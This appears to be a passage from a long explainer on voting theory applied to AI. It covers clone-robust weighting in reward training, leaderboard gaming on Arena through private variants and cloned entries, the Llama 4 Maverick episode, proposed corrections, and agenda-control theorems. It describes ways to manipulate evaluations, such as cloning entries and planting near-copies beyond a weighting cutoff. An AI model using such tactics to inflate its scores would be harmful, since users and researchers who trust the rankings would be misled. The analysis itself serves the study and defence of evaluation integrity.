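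| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

If the simulated annotators follow their instructions, romance beats art 70 to 30, art beats food 70 to 30, and food beats romance 60 to 40. Two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons. The first used the three topics equally often. The second added restaurants as a fourth topic, so about half the answers were about eating.

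The standard reward model scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. Borda scores predict this switch, because extra answers about food lower romance's score from 0.53 to 0.50 and raise art's from 0.50 to 0.55. With the weighted method, the average scores of the three topics stayed roughly the same.

The result is encouraging because nearly every answer was new and appeared in only one comparison, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But the annotators' preferences form a cycle, which makes a Borda ranking easy to change, and the prompts forced the answers into separate topics. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary descriptions of Paris may be more balanced, and that their experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

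### Who decides what counts as close?

The weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. The Paris experiment used a cube with 1,500 dimensions. Many points in the cube correspond to no reasonable answer, although a narrower space gave similar results. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that this boundary is arbitrary and that near-copies can get very different weights, as with the weights of 0.395 and 0.025 in the square.

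Their alternative treats every point in the space as a voter who splits one vote equally among the answers within a fixed radius. Points with no answer within that radius don't vote, so the method needs no outer boundary. Two near-copies have almost the same voters, so they get almost the same weight.

Ideally, a group of near-copies would share exactly the weight that one copy would get alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that even an approximate version of this requirement conflicts with treating symmetric answers equally and giving close answers similar weights. They settle for a weaker property, in which adding a copy barely changes the weights of distant answers. Adding copies may still shift some weight to the group from nearby answers.

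*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any distance measure. The method links every pair of answers closer than some threshold, and treats two answers as equivalent if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other answers. It divides the weight equally among the groups of equivalent answers, then equally within each group. The final weights are an average over thresholds from zero to a cutoff R.

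Suppose someone adds variants of a target answer, all within distance ρ of it, to a slate of n answers. If the average treats all thresholds equally, the combined weight of the target and its variants is at most 2n²ρ/R plus the weight that all answers within R of the target had before the addition. This bound doesn't depend on the number of variants, but it is very loose. With 26 answers and ρ at a twentieth of R, the 2n²ρ/R term alone is about 68, although the combined weight can't exceed 1.

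The method did much better than that in a simulation with those numbers. With equal weights, twenty variants and their target would have taken nearly half of the feed, but the method cut their share to about that of a few independent posts. It also reduced the weight of six similar posts from unconnected users, because a campaign and real agreement can look the same when measured by distance alone. That matters less in reward training, where one model writes every answer.

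The harder problem is when people regard two answers as the same but the chosen measure places them far apart. A model can give identical advice as a letter, a dialogue or a rhyme. If the embedding responds strongly to format, each version gets its own weight and the idea regains the influence that weighting was meant to remove. The measure can also treat different answers as near-copies, since adding the word "not" can reverse a piece of medical advice while leaving most of the text unchanged.

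As with decoys, ordinary reward training wouldn't search for such disguises, but someone who supplies comparison data or selects among whole policies could. Berriaud and colleagues warn that attackers may place copies just beyond the cutoff. Raising the cutoff would catch those copies, but it would also make a larger number of unrelated answers share weight.

Developers could check the distance measure against people's judgments, for instance by testing whether answers with similar embeddings also have low α and β. But that would require many people to rank the same answers, and a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

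## Many entries in a noisy vote: AI leaderboards

Entering copies of a model can help its developer even when voters have no disagreements to exploit. Leaderboards that rank AI models by popular vote collect a limited number of votes for each model, so every score depends partly on luck. A developer who enters the same model five times gets five scores and can advertise the best one.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

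The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names afterwards and counts only votes cast before that. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, as in reward training, except that the candidates are whole AI models and not single answers. Arena reports the scores on the scale that chess uses for Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

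p(x≻y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of x − score of y)/400))

The leading models have similar scores. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the top model beat the 20th about 58 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 56 points. Arena lists a model once it has 1,000 votes. If those votes come from contests against equally good opponents with known scores, the standard error of the model's score is about 11 points. Ordinary luck can therefore move a model three or four places.

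Arena reports this uncertainty by giving each score a confidence interval, and it now also shows a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. But each model still gets its own rank, without ties, and the intervals don't account for how many times a developer tried. A 95 percent interval lies entirely above the model's true score about 2.5 percent of the time. If a developer enters 27 copies of one model, the chance that at least one copy gets such an interval is about 50 percent.

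Another correction, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates to July 2025, gives less weight to battles from more frequent match-ups so that they don't dominate the fit. It doesn't reduce the influence of duplicates, because ten near-identical entries still count as ten opponents.

### Private tests and lucky scores

Developers can also test models on Arena under codenames before releasing them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used this option. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

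"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzed battles collected between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, plus 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A developer could test many variants and release the one with the best score, without the public ever seeing the other scores.

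If a developer tests N variants from the same family and their measured scores are β̂₁, …, β̂_N, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂₁]

whenever the scores vary at all. Part of the gain may be real, because some variants are better than others. The rest is luck. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average, enough for seven or eight places near the top.

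Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not meaningfully different. Based on those intervals, two identical models would probably score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. This fits Arena's reply, but it also supports the researchers' concern, because ordinary noise can separate two copies by several places.

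The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical copies, so Arena's figure seems reasonable for luck alone. The figure leaves out gains from real differences between variants. Arena considers those gains a benefit of testing, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

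Arena also argued that the luck disappears as new votes come in, but how fast it does depends on whether the test votes still count. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model with 1,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, which is expected to be 22 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the expected error falls to about 7 points. If it counts only the new votes, the expected error is zero.

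### Entries as a source of data

Testing many variants also gives a developer more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised their share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent.

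This data can help a developer learn what Arena's voters like. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the exact number, but training on thousands of voters' prompts would probably still help a model win their votes.

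Part of the dispute about unequal treatment came from differing definitions of an open model. Arena said open models had received 40.9 percent of battles, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the researchers. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models to the researchers' count gives about 39 percent.

Arena denied giving large companies special access. It said any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if every developer has the same right to test, those with more models and money can test more.

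### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every test result, limit private variants (for example, to three at a time), retire open and closed models at equal rates, sample models more evenly, and disclose all removals. They counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models.

Arena adopted some of this. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models tested anonymously before release. The label stays until a model has enough new votes. Arena's original promise covered only cases where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

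Arena still has not met the main recommendations. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test as many variants as the system has capacity for. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Readers can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

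### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known controversy over an Arena entry involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and had little to do with luck. Meta released Maverick in April 2025, alongside another Llama 4 model, Scout. Its announcement advertised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". A few days later, LMArena publicly complained that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Willison (2025) reproduces both statements.

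That experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version people could download was different. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Meta's fine print, which described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in them as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

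LMArena then added the public version of Maverick. AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version was optimized for chat and also did well on LMArena.

Fresh votes would not have corrected this score, because voters really did prefer the customized model's answers, but the score belonged to a different product from the one released. Under a separate Arena rule, developers who want a score listed before a model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

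### When an extra copy pays

Hays and colleagues study a version of the problem without private tests, in which every entry is public and stays on the leaderboard. They make the conditions as favorable to Arena's method as possible by assuming that every model has a true quality and that voters choose between models exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. With unlimited votes, the ranking would be correct. Copies exploited disagreement among voters in the elections of earlier sections, but they can't do so here.

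Each developer has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Every pair of entries then gets s votes. A developer benefits when one of its entries comes first, overall or in a category such as open-weight models or models below a certain price. The categories explain why companies enter models with no chance of coming first overall. A developer therefore cares about its best result rather than its average.

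An additional copy has two effects. It gives the developer another random draw, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. It also brings new votes against every other entry, which changes all the fitted scores slightly. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the developer, but it is small. If there are m entries, adding one more changes the probability of a given result by at most

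C/√m + C_m/√s

where C is a constant and C_m depends only on m. (The bound holds for results that correspond to convex sets of scores, such as "this model comes first".)

Their theorem states that entering another copy of a model benefits its developer if there are enough votes and entries and the model is "competitive", meaning that in categories that matter to the developer, both it and some other developer's model have some minimum chance of coming first. Another copy adds nothing if the model is certain to lose or certain to win. Collecting more votes therefore reduces the incentive to enter copies when models differ clearly in quality, because the winner becomes nearly certain. It does so much less when the leading models are almost equally good.

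The simplest example has n developers, each with one model of the same quality. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them enters k copies and the others enter one each, its chance of winning becomes

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, one developer can raise its chance of ranking first from 10 to 36 percent by entering five copies of its model, or to 69 percent by entering twenty, without improving the model.

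The theorem doesn't specify how many votes or entries are enough, so Hays and colleagues ran simulations based on Arena's leaderboards from January 1, 2026. They treated the published scores as the true qualities, generated new votes, and added one to five clones of one model at a time. Some models rose by seven or more places with a single clone. More clones brought further gains, each slightly smaller than the last.

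The largest gains came on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models in a crowded part of the ranking benefited most, since a few extra points moved them past many other models. The best and worst models gained almost nothing.

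The simulations show that a developer could gain places by entering clones even if every voter were honest and Arena's statistical model were exactly right. They are not evidence that companies enter clones for this purpose.

### You rank, we rank

To remove the incentive, Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own entries. Arena would collect votes and fit scores as usual, then lower some of them. If R̂(j) is the fitted score of entry j, its corrected score is

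Ř(j) = the lowest R̂ among j and all entries that the same developer ranked above j

Suppose a developer ranks its models X, Y, Z, in that order, and their fitted scores are 1400, 1420 and 1380. X and Z keep their scores, and Y drops to 1400. Votes can still move Y relative to other companies' models, but can't put it above X.

An example with two identical copies shows why this removes the gain. Suppose each copy is equally likely to score 1310 or 1290, independently of the other, and the developer ranks copy 1 above copy 2. The table shows the developer's best score in each of the four equally likely cases. The last column uses a related method, which averages the two scores when copy 2 scores higher than copy 1.

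| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Best score, no correction | Best score, You-Rank-We-Rank | Best score, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1310 | 1310 | 1310 | 1310 | 1310 |
| 1310 | 1290 | 1310 | 1310 | 1310 |
| 1290 | 1310 | 1310 | 1290 | 1300 |
| 1290 | 1290 | 1290 | 1290 | 1290 |
| **Average** | | **1305** | **1300** | **1302.5** |

A single copy would average 1300. Without a correction, the second copy adds 5 points. With You-Rank-We-Rank, copy 2 can never score above copy 1, so the best score is always copy 1's. The developer must choose its favorite before seeing the votes, so it gets only one chance at a lucky score. The same holds for any number of copies, and Arena never needs to find out which entries are clones.

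Averaging leaves half the gain in place. Researchers tested an averaging method in 2023 at ICML, a large machine learning conference, by asking authors to rank their own papers and using the rankings to adjust reviewers' scores. Hays and colleagues use the minimum instead of the average because their method also has to discourage extra entries.

The new-competitor effect remains. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough votes and entries, submitting copies gives a developer at most a tiny advantage over entering each distinct model once, whatever rankings developers submit. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by about two places.

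If developers rank their models correctly, the correction also never increases the largest error on the leaderboard. Suppose every fitted score is within 10 points of the truth. A model has the lowest true score in the group made up of itself and its developer's better models, so the lowest fitted score in that group must be within 10 points of the model's true score. In the simulations, the corrected rankings were closer to the true order than those from Arena's current method, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. This advantage lasted until the number of errors in developers' own rankings, also counted in swaps, was about equal to the number of models on the leaderboard.

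### Where self-ranking goes wrong

The correction can give a developer a reason to lie. Suppose a developer has a closed model a and a slightly worse open-weight model b. Neither can win overall, but b might win the open-weight category. If the developer truthfully ranks model a first, an unlucky score for model a will lower b's score too. With the numbers in the table, and the two models nearly equal, this lowers b's score by about 5 points on average. The developer can avoid this by ranking b first.

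One variant applies the correction separately within each category. The closed model then has no effect on b's score among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues prove that if developers enter each model once, telling the truth is optimal for any number of votes. However, Arena must define every category in advance, and two models may appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

Developers may also not know which of their models people will prefer. Under the basic method, a wrong ranking leaves a good model capped by a worse one, however many votes come in. This matters because the purpose of the vote is to find out which model people prefer.

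A second variant therefore applies the cap only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once enough votes separate two models, the developer's opinion no longer matters, and the ranking eventually becomes correct. The guarantee against cloning weakens by α, the probability that at least one of the confidence intervals is wrong. Private tests can also help a developer compare its own models and submit an informed ranking, provided Arena ignores the test votes when it calculates public scores.

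The proofs assume that all entries arrive together, but companies enter models throughout the year. A developer could enter one copy, wait for its score, and then enter another copy ranked above it, repeating this until one gets a lucky score. Hays and colleagues point out this weakness but do not solve it. Continued voting would gradually reduce the lucky copy's score, but the company might already have advertised that score. The method also depends on knowing who owns each entry, so a developer could avoid the cap by entering copies under several names.

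Arena has not adopted self-ranking. Its policy and its changelog through October 26, 2026 include no rule against clones.

### Copies of other companies' models

Self-ranking limits only how a developer's own entries rank relative to one another. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of adding copies of unrelated models. Using about 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models, they searched for the model whose copies would help each one most. Ten such copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth, the largest gain. Most gains were between one and seven places.

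The method works like the decoys in earlier sections, because a model benefits from opponents that it beats more often than its rivals do. Ranking those opponents below your own model, as You-Rank-We-Rank would require, does not change your score. The largest gains are probably overstated, though. A real copy would have received new votes, but the experiment gave each copy the same recorded results as the original, so any luck in those results counted eleven times.

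Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection against this kind of manipulation. They suggest giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall, following a variant of Borda in which first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on. This reduced the largest gain from manipulation from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

### Ratings that ignore copies

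A clone-invariant rating avoids the problem in principle, whoever owns the copies. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. If T(x,t) is model x's score on task t, a player who chooses x against y gets T(x,t) − T(y,t), and the opponent gets the negative of that. The third player gets the size of the difference, and so prefers tasks that separate the models.

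The method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution σ over combined choices from which no player could gain, on average, by always making one fixed choice instead. The rating of model x is the average change in a player's payoff from switching to x:

rating(x) = E[payoff from x − payoff from the choice σ gave]

where the other players' choices still come from σ. Ratings are never above zero, since otherwise switching would pay. There may be many equilibria, so the method selects one set of ratings by making the highest rating as low as possible, fixing the ratings that can't go lower, and repeating this for the rest.

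Adding an exact clone of a model doesn't change the ratings, because the clone offers the same payoffs as the original. Any probability that σ gave to the original can be split between the two, so the same ratings remain possible and the method selects the same ones. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal amounts on a single task. All three models get a rating of zero. If a second copy of C is added, all four get zero, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit would put B first because it now has two opponents it usually beats. When only two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss, these ratings match those of an older method, Nash averaging, up to a constant.

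Marris and colleagues tried the method on LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks. Four models tied for first (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) because each was especially strong at something. This tie is less convenient for someone who wants one winner, but arguably more accurate. They couldn't use Arena's data because it compares only two models on each prompt, and their method needs results for every model on every task.

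This requirement also limits what the method can do about luck. Two identical models that receive separate votes will have slightly different results, so the data no longer show them as clones, and the luckier one can still get a higher rating. *Deviation Ratings* removes the influence of repeated results, but it is You-Rank-We-Rank that removes the benefit of entering the same model several times for more chances at a lucky rating.

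Clones can make a ranking less accurate even if nobody tries to profit from them. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which adding clones to a contest among eight agents generally increased errors in the ranking of the original eight. With complete rankings, clones would not affect how Ranked Pairs orders the original agents, but the methods in these simulations had only samples. Errors probably increased in part because comparisons used on clones left fewer for telling the original agents apart.

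## The power to invent new options

Copies and decoys work by changing which alternatives appear alongside an existing option. A generator can also write a new option that appeals to just enough voters to beat the current one.

Suppose a proposer divides 100 points among three voters and keeps whatever is left over. The starting division is (34, 33, 33), which leaves the proposer with nothing. The proposer then puts new divisions to the vote one at a time, each against the latest winner. Each voter chooses the division that gives them more.

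| Proposal | Voters in favor | Left for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| (51, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 | 48 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2 and 3 | 97 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but all three voters prefer the starting division to the last one. The four divisions therefore form a majority cycle.

The proposer can get at most 97 points if shares must be whole numbers. A winning proposal must raise two voters' shares, so at least two voters have something after the first vote. Any later winning proposal must also raise two voters' shares. At most one of those two has nothing beforehand, so one must receive at least 1 point and the other at least 2.

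The proposer also relies on voters never comparing the latest proposal with the starting division. If all four divisions were on one slate, Borda would put the starting division first with 6 points and (0, 1, 2) last with 3.

### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey showed how general this problem is in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). He treats options as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of military spending. Each of at least three voters has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. If every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, then any option x can be connected to any option y by a sequence of options in which each beats the one before.

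An unbeaten option is rare in this setting. With an odd number of voters, it usually requires one voter's ideal point to be exactly in the middle and the others to be in pairs on opposite sides of it.

The case of three voters shows why the theorem holds. Suppose their ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. If we reflect the current option across the line through two of the corners, the reflection is exactly as far from those two voters as the current option is. A point just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both, so it wins two to one.

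If the proposer starts at the center of the triangle and uses the three sides in turn, six of these votes move the option almost three side lengths away. Every point within one and a half side lengths of the center is then closer to all three voters than the current option is, so the proposer can reach any such point in one more vote. To reach a point farther out, the proposer first repeats the reflections.

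*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to voters who don't judge options by distance. Their preferences must be continuous, and no two voters may have locally identical preferences. The sequence can end at an option that every voter likes less than some alternative, as in the 100-point example.

The theorem proves that a path exists, but following it takes a proposer who knows everyone's preferences, has no rivals and can call enough votes. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find that moving toward the center is much easier than moving away from it. They use the "yolk", which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that meets every median line, a line with no more than half the voters on either side. A winning proposal can lie at most two yolk radii farther from the yolk's center than the option it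 beats. In the triangle, the radius is about 0.29 side lengths, so getting almost three side lengths away takes at least six votes.

### Do voters gain from looking ahead?

The voters in these examples think only about the current vote. Voter 1 might reject (50, 50, 0) if they worked out where it leads. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such foresight protects voters.

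In their model, one agenda setter makes every proposal, and everyone knows how many rounds there will be. In each round, a majority chooses between the proposal and the current policy. The policy that wins the last round takes effect. The setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, but can choose each one after seeing the previous vote. Voters know one another's preferences and the setter's, and vote according to the final outcomes they expect.

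Suppose voters say no when they would get the same either way, and know how the proposer chooses between equally profitable divisions. The proposals are then slightly different, but three rounds are still enough for the proposer to take 97 of the 100 points.

| Round | Current division | Proposal | Final result if it fails | Final result if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (34, 33, 33) | (0, 34, 34) | (1, 35, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
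| 2 | (0, 34, 34) | (1, 35, 0) | (1, 35, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 35, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 35, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

Voters 1 and 3 support all three proposals. In the first round, voter 1 votes to drop from 34 points to 0 because voting yes leads to a final share of 2 points, while voting no leads to 1. The equal division can't survive, because if it were still in place in the last round, the proposer would offer (0, 34, 34), and voters 2 and 3 would accept. All three voters would do better by agreeing to reject everything, but none can trust the others to keep that agreement.

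In general, let φ(x) be the setter's favorite among x and the options that a majority prefers to x. With one round left, the setter proposes φ(x). With two left, voters know that rejecting a proposal leads to φ(x), so the setter can get its favorite among φ(x) and the options that a majority prefers to φ(x), which is φ(φ(x)). After T rounds, the result is φ applied T times to the starting policy.

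Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if, for every option except the setter's favorite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that, with a finite number of options and no indifference between them, enough rounds let the setter get its favorite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

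The 100-point example does not quite meet this condition because nothing the proposer prefers can beat (2, 0, 1). If the points can be divided without limit, the proposer can take all 100. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), calculates how many rounds this takes. If a proposal needs q out of n votes, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough, provided that indifferent voters always break the same tie the same way. Three rounds are therefore enough for any requirement up to two-thirds, and ten are enough when 90 out of 100 votes are required. A single voter with a veto would stop the proposer from taking that voter's share.

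When options are points in a space and voters prefer those closer to their ideal points, the problem is almost always manipulable if there are at least three dimensions. With two dimensions, it is not manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A setter can therefore gain by combining a two-issue dispute with a third issue, even one already settled the way the setter wants.

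These results reversed an earlier, more hopeful view. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that foresight limits a setter who must announce the full sequence of proposals in advance. Such a setter can reach only options that beat the starting policy or beat something that does. In the 100-point example, this setter could get at most 64 points, by announcing (1, 35, 0) followed by (0, 34, 34). Being free to choose each proposal after the previous vote gives the setter another 33 points.

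But the fixed deadline is essential. Suppose the setter likes w best, then x, y and z. Majorities prefer w to x, x to y, and y to z, but they prefer y to w, and z to both w and x. Starting from z, the setter gets w if there are three rounds. If the process continues until the setter stops or loses a vote, the setter gets only y. A majority would like to move from y to x, but they know the setter would then replace x with w, which they like less than y. With a deadline, the setter can make x the last proposal, and voters know it is final.

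In each round, the setter needs only to propose its favorite among the options that would win, as if that round were the last. The same proposals work whether or not voters look ahead. A company that updates a chatbot could follow this pattern without intending to if it repeatedly tests new versions against the current one and releases the most profitable version that a majority prefers. Also comparing each version with much older ones would help reveal a decline like the one from (34, 33, 33) to (2, 0, 1).

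Reward training alone might follow a cycle, as in the section on reward training, but it wouldn't steer toward the division that leaves the most points for someone else. That would happen only if the developer chose among winning options for its own reasons, or if the reward included the developer's interests.

### Limits on what a proposer can do

Inventing options gives a proposer much less power when people disagree along a single line and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their ideal point. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point then beats every other option. Miller (2014) gives the proof in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. If a rival option lies to the left of the median, the median voter and everyone to the right prefer the median, and together they are a majority.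 The same argument applies to rivals on the right. New options on the same line therefore can't create a cycle.

The median option may not win when only one person can propose. Suppose the current policy is 0, the median voter's ideal is 40 and the proposer's is 100. If voters judge options by distance from their ideals, the proposer can offer 79. The median voter accepts because 79 is 39 away from 40, while the current policy is 40 away. After that, the proposer can't get any closer to 100. If any voter could make a proposal, somebody could offer 40, which beats everything else.

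With more dimensions, competition still limits proposers to the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. A party that wants to win has no reason to offer B, since A does at least as well against every possible rival. *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 2003) reports that two parties who care only about winning choose uncovered positions in equilibrium, even if they have to choose at random (see the next section).

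In the 100-point example, competition would take almost all of the proposer's profit. Suppose two rivals each announce a division, and a majority chooses between the two divisions. A division that leaves two or more points for the proposer is covered, because the proposer could give one more point to each of two voters, and the resulting division would beat the original and do at least as well against any other. Competing proposers would therefore keep at most one point. They might still treat a minority badly, since (50, 50, 0) is uncovered.

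When options are points in a space, the uncovered set is usually near the center of the voters' ideal points. Banks and colleagues show that if those ideal points are random draws from a symmetric distribution, the uncovered set shrinks toward the center as the number of voters grows. This result makes McKelvey's theorem less alarming for large elections with competing parties, but it doesn't constrain a setter who has no competitors and can choose proposals round by round.

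Taking turns making proposals isn't enough to prevent one proposer from controlling the outcome either. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo study a legislature whose members make proposals one after another, with each successful proposal replacing the previous one. In several common models of dividing benefits, the last proposer is effectively a dictator if enough members get a turn.

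Another approach is to restrict the proposals. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one dimension at a time, so that each vote has a median. In the triangle example, if one issue runs along the bottom side and the other runs straight up, the midpoint of the bottom side is stable because no change to either issue alone would win a majority. But the result depends on how the issues are defined. If one ran along a different side of the triangle, the midpoint of that side would be stable instead.

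Requiring a larger majority can also help. Banks and colleagues cite Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff, who showed in 1988 that an unbeaten option exists if a proposal needs at least 64 percent of the vote to pass and voters' ideal points are distributed in a suitably smooth, single-humped way. A 64 percent threshold would not help the three voters dividing 100 points, because any two of them already make up 67 percent of the vote.

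### The voting rule affects what people invent

Candidates who can choose their own positions will look for ones that the voting rule rewards. The political scientist Gary Cox compared these incentives across voting rules, most fully in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (Cox, 1990). *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) gives a simple version with two positions, Left and Right. A fraction Q of voters prefers Left, and K candidates each choose a position. Cox's threshold Q* is the largest fraction of voters whose preferred position every candidate can safely ignore.

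Suppose each voter gives 1 point to their favorite candidate, 0 to their least favorite, and something in between to the others. If one candidate moves to Left while the others stay at Right, that candidate gets 1 point from each Left voter and nothing from anyone else, for an average of Q points per voter. The move fails if Q is below the average number of points per candidate on a ballot, so the threshold is

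Q* = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

where sᵢ is the number of points for place i. Approval voting, under which voters may support as many candidates as they like, needs a separate proof. The table also includes veto, which amounts to a vote for everyone except one candidate.

| Rule | Threshold | With three candidates | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/K | 33% | 10% |
| Borda | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
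| Approval | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| Veto | (K − 1)/K | 67% | 90% |

With ten candidates under plurality, a candidate who appeals to 11 percent of voters can beat nine others who split the remaining 89 percent. Under veto, where each voter votes against one candidate, all ten may side with the 11 percent. A candidate who switched to the majority's side would lose, because the whole minority would vote against that candidate while the majority split its votes among the other nine. Borda and approval favor the majority's position with any number of candidates.

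The same incentives affect how candidates distribute benefits. In Myerson's example, the winner can either divide a budget of 1 euro per voter or spend it on a public good worth B euros to each voter. All the candidates promise the public good only if B is at least 1/Q*. Otherwise, one of them could win by promising each member of a small group slightly more than B euros. With ten candidates, the public good must be worth at least 10 euros per voter under plurality, but only 2 under Borda or approval.

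Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, lets candidates promise a different amount to each voter, as long as the average is 1. Let F(x) be the share of voters to whom a candidate promises less than x. Under plurality, a promise of x wins a vote if it beats K − 1 rival promises, which happens with probability F(x)^(K−1). In equilibrium, each extra euro must buy the same chance of a vote. This gives

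F(x) = (x/K)^(1/(K−1))

for promises between 0 and K. With two candidates, promises are spread evenly between 0 and 2 euros. With ten, half the voters are offered less than 2 cents, while a few are offered almost 10 euros. Under Borda, a promise earns points in proportion to F(x), so promises stay evenly spread between 0 and 2 however many candidates there are.

These models assume that voters take all the candidates equally seriously. In real plurality elections, voters often abandon candidates who seem unlikely to win, which can leave only two serious contenders and a threshold of one half. Myerson cites Brazil's legislative elections as a case where narrow appeals did flourish. Many candidates from the same party compete for each supporter's single vote, and Barry Ames found that they built small, separate bases of support.

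Some research on extreme positions points in a similar direction. Myerson and Weber find that in three-candidate races, plurality voting places little restriction on the winner's position, while approval voting leads to a winner at the median. But Barbaro, in *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, starts with an already polarized electorate and finds little evidence that approval voting would reduce polarization.

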